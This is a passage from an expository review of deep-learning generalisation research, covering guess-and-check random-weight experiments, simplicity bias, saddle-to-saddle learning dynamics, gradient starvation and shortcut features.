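The same architecture can therefore have a useful guarantee when trained on real labels and none when trained on random ones. Real networks have many parameters, but they can often compress well after training. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

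Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object to explanations of this kind. They argue that classical theory proves that small classes of models generalise, whereas the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of an individual model without a theorem connecting that simplicity to good predictions. How simple a model looks also depends on the language used to describe it. For instance, the curves sin(α*x*) have a single parameter, but varying α can separate suitably chosen points in any way.

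The objection does not defeat Wilson's argument outright, because the bound does connect an individual hypothesis's prior to its error. But the bound does not depend on simplicity, since a prior that favoured long descriptions would give equally valid guarantees. It also still depends, in a way, on the number of hypotheses, because at most 1,000 of them can each have a prior of one in 1,000 or more. Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that simplicity alone is not the explanation. The useful guarantees depend on a further fact about the world, that functions with short descriptions often fit photographs and text.

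### Drawing weights at random

The prior in the bound need not play any part in training, so the bound doesn't explain why training finds functions with short descriptions. Vardi's survey gives the usual answer, that most solutions that fit the data perfectly generalise badly, but gradient methods favour the ones that generalise well. Wilson thinks that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that generalise badly, so nearly any search would find a good one. These views conflict less than they seem to, because solutions can be counted as functions or as weight settings.

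The first table suggests that the architecture matters. The small Inception network and the fully connected networks all fitted the true labels perfectly, but their test accuracies differed by more than 30 points. The choice of optimiser may matter less. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports training one convolutional network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free methods. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well.

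Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further and removed training altogether. They drew every weight at random, checked whether the network classified all the training images correctly, and drew again if it did not. This "guess and check" procedure quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. A function that labels images by coin toss fits 32 of them about once in 4 billion tries. They therefore used between 2 and 32 images from two classes, and LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters.

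The networks they found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions take up more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. Bad solutions do exist, since the same LeNet can fit the training images and misclassify all 10,000 test images.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues had drawn from between −1 and 1. In LeNet, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten makes the outputs ten times larger but leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the range doesn't affect guess and check. It strongly affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs, which bring the loss and its gradient close to zero once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary.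 Training then stalls with the boundary still close to some of the images.

With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD starting from those large weights averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test images, against 82.8% for guess and check. Starting from the smaller weights that researchers normally use, SGD averaged 96.3%. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train 500 networks that guess and check had found. These networks already made no training errors, but SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%.

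Part of the dispute is over which networks count as fitting the data equally well. Guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors. SGD keeps changing such a network, because the loss continues to fall as the boundary moves away from the training images. Chiang and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing networks with similar losses, after rescaling the weights. According to slides for a talk on their work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, SGD would do "much much better" without the adjustment. Peleg and Hein found that properly initialised SGD reaches much lower losses than guess and check, with hardly any overlap between the two. When they stopped SGD after one pass through the data, the losses did overlap, and SGD still did better at the same loss.

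So SGD has a bias of its own in these experiments, and its success at lowering the loss explains only some of it. But guess and check, which doesn't use gradient descent, also did much better than chance. If every way of labelling the test images were equally likely, functions that fitted the 16 training images would average 50% accuracy on the test images. Random weights that fitted the training images averaged 83%.

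### More training images

Sixteen images are very few, and more data might change the balance. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used up to 600 images in ten classes by restricting every weight to 1 or −1. Their basic network had 75,958 parameters. They estimated how many of the 2^75,958 possible networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, rather than guessing weights at random until a network fit the data.

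They did this with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is less likely to return to a combination the more often it has visited it. This pushes the walk towards the very rare networks that fit everything. The size of the correction needed to make it visit all combinations equally often shows how common each one is. The table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the test accuracy from gradient training, which used Adam and the whole training set at each step.

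| Training images | Handwritten digits: random / trained | Clothing: random / trained |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% / 58.7% | 31.7% / 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% / 83.2% | 62.1% / 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% / 88.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |

The gap fell from 30 points to 13.5 on the digits and from 27 to 9 on the clothing. Pakman and colleagues think this resolves a contradiction in the literature. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images in their main experiments and found a clear advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues used much more data in a 2026 study, and in many of their models the most common perfect fits matched or beat highly tuned SGD.

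The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it depends on how one measures the gap between random and trained networks. The difference in accuracy must shrink as both accuracies approach 100%. On the digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so the advantage of training grew by this measure. On the clothing images, the advantage shrank by either measure, with the ratio of errors falling from 1.7 to 1.4. Six hundred images is also a small training set, and networks whose weights can take only two values may behave differently from ordinary ones.

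Pakman and colleagues also trained networks on small random batches, which did worse than using the whole training set in 16 of 18 comparisons. Training's advantage over random sampling therefore does not come from the randomness in SGD.

It is less clear how the architecture's own preference changes with size. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, a 2025 theoretical study, analysed guess and check in matrix factorization, where the model is a product of several tables of numbers. It proved that random models that fit the training data perfectly generalize worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. The experiments on image networks found other patterns.

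| Study | Random fits in wider networks | Random fits in deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | About the same | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Better | Mixed |
| *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* | Worse | Better |

The three studies used different models and amounts of data, and no simple rule explains all their results. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, widening the network helped SGD but not random sampling, so that benefit came from training. Extra depth hurt random sampling and usually SGD as well, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

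### Why random networks often compute simple functions

Random weights can produce some functions more often than others. For example, a network with one ReLU unit might compute *v* × max(0, *wx*) for positive inputs *x*. If *w* is negative, the output is 0 for every input, whatever *v* is. Half of all random settings therefore compute the same constant function, while the other half are spread over lines of every slope. The biomorphs' unused genes had the same effect, because every value of those genes produced the same figure.

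Larger networks show a similar inequality. According to Pakman and colleagues, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported in 2019 that the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. Camargo and Louis also co-wrote the biomorph study, whose result has the same mathematical form.

These frequencies can serve as the prior in Wilson's bound. If one random network in a million computes a certain function, and that function fits 1,000 training examples, its error on new examples is at most 9% with 95% confidence. The architecture supplies the probabilities, so nobody has to choose a language for describing functions. The bound is useful only for data that some fairly common function fits. Theorists have proved that, in some cases of this kind, networks picked at random from those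 that fit the training data perfectly also generalise. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites a proof for noiseless labels that a network of the assumed type could have produced.

The best evidence that the architecture itself favours simple solutions comes from changing it. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes repeating Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiment, which still found good solutions with a different loss function but not with an architecture built to have no bias towards simple functions. Guess and check takes no gradient steps, so gradient descent cannot explain the difference. This is the test of altering the generator, and here it isolates the effect of the map from weights to functions more cleanly than an experiment with SGD could.

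Chris Mingard and colleagues have made the strongest case that this map also explains most of what SGD does. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum post, divides their argument into two claims: training is more likely to find functions that occupy a large volume of weight space, and simple functions occupy most of that space. In a 2021 paper, Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, which picks each function that fits the data with a probability proportional to its frequency under random weights. They concluded that the two behave alike.

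Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks. If SGD came to resemble random sampling as networks widened, the gap between the two should shrink, but in their experiments it grew with width. Because they tested small networks trained on few images, this does not settle what happens in large networks with plenty of data.

In 2025, Mingard and colleagues published further evidence for what they call an inbuilt Occam's razor, a bias towards simple functions that networks have even with random weights. When they altered networks to weaken this bias, generalisation got worse. This fits their view, but the alteration may also have changed how SGD moves through the space of weights, so the result is less decisive than the experiment without gradients.

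### How much of the bias belongs to gradient descent

In the experiment with zeros and sevens, gradient descent can explain only part of the preference for simple solutions, although the phrase "implicit bias of gradient descent" suggests that it explains all of it. Accuracy rose from 50% to 83% with guess and check, which does not use gradient descent. Gradient descent can explain the further rise to about 95%. The sizes of these two gains depend on the data, the network's width and the starting weights, so they are not a general measure of how much each factor contributes. The effect of gradient descent also depends on the architecture, as the squared parameters in the linear example showed.

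Developmental bias raises the same problem of attribution, because some of the pattern in evolved forms comes from the genotype-phenotype map. Attributing the whole pattern to selection would be the same mistake as crediting gradient descent with everything a trained network gets right. The strict constraint claim fails for these networks because training can reach bad solutions. The direction claim has more support. The frequencies of solutions under random weights predict that trained networks will usually do much better than chance, although in most of these experiments they underestimate how well the networks do.

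Frequencies under random weights also predict the result of training better for a network that starts from random weights than for one that has already been trained. Liu and colleagues' networks had the same architecture, and so the same frequencies, whichever start they were given, but plain SGD left those with a bad start near where their earlier training had put them. The same limitation applied to the biomorphs, because a form's overall frequency is little help in predicting whether a particular figure can mutate into it.

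## Learning order: strong patterns first, weak patterns late or never

A network's starting point matters, and so does the order in which it learns the patterns in its data. Patterns it learns early in a training run can affect when, or whether, it learns the rest.

### The learning curve of one pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how long a linear network with two layers of weights takes to learn each pattern, meaning a link between a combination of inputs and a combination of outputs. In a list of animals, for example, being a bird goes with having wings and feathers. The pattern's strength, *s*, measures how strongly the two combinations are correlated.

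One weight in the first layer, *v*, and one in the second, *w*, carry the pattern through the network. The amount learned is their product, *a* = *vw*, and training reduces

*L* = ½(*s* − *vw*)²

The slope for each weight contains the other weight. With very small steps, *v* grows at the rate *w*(*s* − *a*) and *w* at the rate *v*(*s* − *a*), so their product grows at the rate (*v*² + *w*²)(*s* − *a*). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and *v*² + *w*² is 2*a*. The growth rate is then

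d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The factor *s* − *a* is the remaining error, which slows learning near the end. The factor *a* slows it at the beginning, because a pattern that has barely entered the network produces barely any gradient. The result is an S-shaped curve. Starting from an amount *a*₀, the time to reach half of *s* is

*t* = ln[(*s* − *a*₀)/*a*₀] / 2*s*

| Starting amount | Time to learn half of a pattern of strength 4 | Time to learn half of a pattern of strength 1 |
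|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 0.000001 | 1.90 | 6.91 |
| 0 | never | never |

Starting from 0.001, the network has learned 99% of the strong pattern by time 1.61, but only about 2.4% of the weak one. Making the starting value a thousand times smaller adds about 0.86 time units for the strong pattern and 3.45 for the weak one. If the starting value is exactly zero, the network learns neither pattern, because each weight's slope is zero. This constraint is strict but very fragile, since even the slightest random change to both weights in the same direction removes it.

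The second layer causes both the order and the block. In a one-layer linear model trained on the same data, *a* grows at the rate *s* − *a*, so a model starting from zero learns half of each pattern by time 0.69, regardless of the pattern's strength.

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights keep the patterns separate. Saxe and colleagues found that it also works well when the starting weights are small and random. They tested it on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that items on nearby branches had similar features. A nonlinear network with tanh units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, followed roughly the same curves, though the researchers warned that this similarity probably depends on the task.

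A linear network can also miss a weak pattern because it has too few hidden units. If the data contain patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1 and the hidden layer has two units, the network learns the first two patterns and never learns the third. The architecture limits the network to two patterns, and gradient descent determines which two. Solutions with a different pair exist, but they are unstable, so a small disturbance causes the network to move away from them during training.

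### Learning in stages

During a run like this, the loss falls steeply as the network learns the strong pattern, then stays almost flat until the network starts learning the weak one quickly. On the flat stretch, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, as at the top of a mountain pass.

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Yedi Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) extended this picture to ReLU networks, convolutional networks and simplified versions of attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words. They measure a solution's complexity by how many units (hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) it needs. In many cases, a wide network first finds the best solution that one unit could express, stays near it for a while,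 and then moves to a solution that needs two.

This happens because identical units receive identical gradients. If a network's 100 units all started with the same weights, they would stay identical, and the network would behave like a single unit. Small random differences in the starting weights let the units diverge, but these differences can take a long time to grow.

In linear networks, every unit turns towards the strongest remaining pattern, so the data determine the order of learning. In simplified attention, one unit grows faster than the others. The simplest example is a weight that grows at a rate equal to its own square. If one such weight starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 after 499 time units. By then the second has reached only about 0.002.

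These two mechanisms imply different responses to the same change, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. When they made all the patterns equally strong, a linear network learned them all at once after an initial delay, while simplified attention still learned in stages. Adding units hardly affected the linear network but shortened the flat stretches in attention's learning, because with more units the largest starting values are closer together.

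Networks do not always learn in stages. Larger random starting weights shorten the flat stretches and can remove them. Zhang and colleagues also think tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, which supports the earlier warning about relying on one task.

Theory covers less of what happens in deep networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* analyzes the first escape when weights start near zero. Along the best escape route, one pattern dominates the deeper layers. In the sixteenth layer, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other. Proving that deeper networks go from saddle to saddle throughout training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025).

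The evidence for language models covers what they learn early, but not whether they pass near saddles. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that researchers should study how models change during training, reviews several findings about early learning. Networks trained with SGD first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models form a bigram subnetwork, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. This resembles the order in the linear network, but a model could learn bigrams early without following the same equation.

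The paper also raises a rival explanation, that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and frequent patterns in real data may tend to be simple. The linear derivation cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it depends only on a pattern's correlation with the output, which could be high because the pattern is simple or because it is frequent. Separating them would require data in which the complex patterns are the frequent ones.

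The order can even reverse. In most of the settings compared in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), networks learned simpler mappings faster. But when a ResNet learned from images with Adam instead of SGD, the simpler mappings took longer. An order that depends on the optimizer and the architecture is unlikely to be a general law, though it may be predictable within one set-up.

### Two features that predict the same label

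In the linear network, learning the strong pattern does not slow the weak one, because each accounts for a different part of the output. But when two features predict the same label, learning one can slow the learning of the other. Suppose a network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can fit the book perfectly by learning to follow the arrows. After that, it has no errors left for training to correct by teaching it chess.

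*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea for classifiers in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). With the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*), where *m* is again positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one. This factor is 0.5 when *m* is 0, about 0.0067 when *m* is 5 and about 0.000045 when *m* is 10. If the first feature alone brings *m* to 5, a second feature that would have taken an hour to learn at *m* = 0 takes about three days. If it brings *m* to 10, the second feature takes more than a year.

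The effect can be lasting rather than just a delay. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that, for two features in a simplified model of very wide networks, strengthening one can reduce the network's response to the other at the end of training. Their proof includes a small penalty on large weights, which gives training a definite end point, so training for longer would not remove the effect.

They illustrated this with two crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points.

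Mutation keeps producing new forms even in a well-adapted population, but gradient descent barely changes a network once its errors are small.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how completely a network can ignore a useful feature. In their main artificial dataset, each example had 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to predict its class. The first number was simple, positive for one class and negative for the other. The other 49 were complex, with values in five slabs that alternated between the classes, so using any one of them required a boundary with four linear pieces.

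Researchers tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's values in the test data with values drawn from other examples, which removed any connection with the class. They then measured how well the network's outputs separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 complex features left it at 1.00 and hardly changed the network's confidence. The same happened with 249 complex features.

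Shah and colleagues found a similar result with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above each photograph of a truck, then trained networks to tell the two classes apart. Four convolutional networks, including ResNet50, relied entirely on the digits, even though one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The difference in strength between the features helps explain why the network relied on the simple one. Suppose a feature has three slabs, with one class in the middle and the other split evenly between the two sides. The average value is then the same for both classes, so the feature has no linear correlation with the class, and its strength in Saxe and colleagues' terms is zero. A ReLU network can use such a feature only by combining several units, and by the time it learns to do so, learning the simple feature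 may have removed most of the error.

Gradient starvation does not fully explain these experiments. In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of new examples, leaving errors that the seven-slab features could correct, since each still predicted every example. The networks still ignored the slabs and reached about 95% on new data, and tuning the step size, batch size, momentum and weight penalty did not change this. They fit between 98% and almost 100% of their training examples, so they must have corrected most of the remaining training errors in some other way, probably by memorising the exceptions. A network may therefore fail to learn the feature that would best correct its remaining errors.

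### Interventions that worked and interventions that failed

Longer training, different data or a different starting point should lead these networks to learn the feature they neglected if they have only a preference for the simple one, but not if a constraint prevents them from learning it. The results are split between these two outcomes.

Longer training let the linear network learn the weak pattern, where that pattern had its own error to correct. It did not work for the two crescents, and neither did a penalty on large weights, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), Adam or a different architecture. For the slab features, Shah and colleagues tried several optimizers, activation functions and forms of regularization without success. Combining independently trained networks and training networks on examples altered to fool them each made the predictions somewhat more robust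 but left the complex features unused.

When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. This refutes the strict constraint claim that the architecture cannot learn the complex features. But removing the simple feature is a drastic intervention, a bit like breeding for a rare form after making the common one fatal.

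Changing the loss also worked. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which they call spectral decoupling. For one example, the loss becomes

log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (λ/2)*m*²

Without the second term, a network can always reduce the loss by becoming more confident. With λ at 0.1, the loss is smallest when *m* is about 1.6 and rises beyond that. A network that used only horizontal position to separate the crescents would be too confident about points far from the boundary and not confident enough about those close to it. Vertical position helps correct both errors, and with this penalty the network learned the curved boundary.

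They also tried the penalty on two image tasks. In the first, networks had to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could predict at most 75% of them. The second task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so a network could do well on average by associating blond hair with women.

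| Training method | Coloured digits | Hair colour: average | Hair colour: blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Penalty on outputs | 68.4% | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| A method that also uses group information | 67.1% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

The last row shows a different method for each task. The digit method needs two sets of training images in which colour is reliable to different degrees, and the hair-colour method needs explicit information about the misleading association. The penalty on outputs needs neither, but Pezeshki and colleagues chose its strength for the digits with access to the test conditions, and for hair colour they used a variant with four adjustable settings. The digit result therefore shows that a network can learn the neglected feature without changes to its data, but not that someone unaware of the colour problem would have found the right setting.

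The network trained with the penalty still used colour. When the test images contained colour but no digits, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, because colour now usually indicated the wrong answer. But the network trained with the penalty made less confident predictions from colour, so shape could outweigh it when both were present. For comparison, a network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%.

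In these experiments, the neglected features were available but hard to learn through ordinary training. The complex features had no measurable effect on the predictions, so "preference" is too weak a term for the bias. It can accurately be called a constraint, but only for a particular combination of data, loss and training method.

A useful further test with the slab features would be to train a network without the simple feature until it had learned the complex ones, then restore the simple feature and continue training. If the network kept using the complex features, the order of learning would explain much of the earlier neglect of them. If it stopped using them, something in the loss or the architecture must favour the simple feature even when the complex ones are learned first.

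### Noise that a network never fits

The strongest evidence for a constraint is a network that never starts to fit the noise in its data. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on examples with five inputs. The correct output was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. The networks had enough units to fit every example exactly, noise included.

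With small training sets, the networks did so. With more than about 3,000 examples, they ended close to the ordinary least-squares fit, the weighted sum with the smallest total squared error. In a slightly more restricted setting, Boursier and Flammarion proved that a network ends there no matter how long it trains or how many units it has.

This happens because units that start with very small weights initially change direction much faster than size. If there are many examples, their noise largely averages out, and nearly all the units turn towards the few directions that match the underlying pattern. The network then behaves as if it had only a few units, too few to fit thousands of separate errors. After training on 5,000 examples, 91% of the units pointed almost exactly along the least-squares direction or its opposite, compared with 31% after training on 500.

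The block was nearly complete in the experiments, but a few units failed to line up and later grew to fit a few data points, which slightly reduced the training error. The proof requires small starting weights and at least roughly as many examples as the cube of the number of inputs. But similar results with Adam, smaller steps and smoother units suggest that the effect does not depend on any one detail of the training procedure.

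These networks had a different task from the image classifiers that fitted random labels, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Boursier and Flammarion note that exact fits are common in classification but much harder to reach when a network has to predict a number. More training examples also strengthened the block here, although one might have expected them to help the network learn everything in the data.

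The network's predictions on new data improved because what it failed to learn was noise. But the same early alignment can also leave a large network stuck at a poor solution, as Boursier and Flammarion (2024) showed with a simple dataset they constructed in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*.

### Tasks that need complicated functions

A preference for simple functions helps only if the task has a simple solution. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this preference does not help. They attribute it mainly to the architecture, especially to ReLU units, so they varied the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output), which they described by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed function, and an outer loop changed the function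 to improve the network's accuracy on data it had not trained on.

For image classification, this search brought almost no benefit. When it started from ReLU, it found an activation function very similar to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that researchers already use widely. But when networks had to give a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the new activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the networks that used them computed more complicated functions of the image.

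A preference for more complex functions also helped with tables of data such as dates and categories. A small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and decision trees handle this well because they split the data at sharp thresholds. On 16 such datasets, ordinary fully connected networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, so a general preference for complex functions would not have worked either.

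Teney and colleagues also studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but finds a general solution, one that also works on new examples, only much later. On one kind of arithmetic problem, networks with a learned activation function reached that solution about ten times as fast. Across 22 such tasks, a single function learned on all of them raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. Some ReLU networks never found the general solution, and some networks with learned functions found it but got worse with further training.

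Finally, Teney and colleagues returned to images that combine handwritten digits with photographs, now with ten classes. In the training images, both parts predicted the label. Networks with ReLU units used only the digits, and they did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned one activation function on validation images where only the digit predicted the label and another on images where only the photograph did. Each shifted the networks towards the corresponding part, although the training images stayed the same. The shift towards photographs was incomplete, and with enough further training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.
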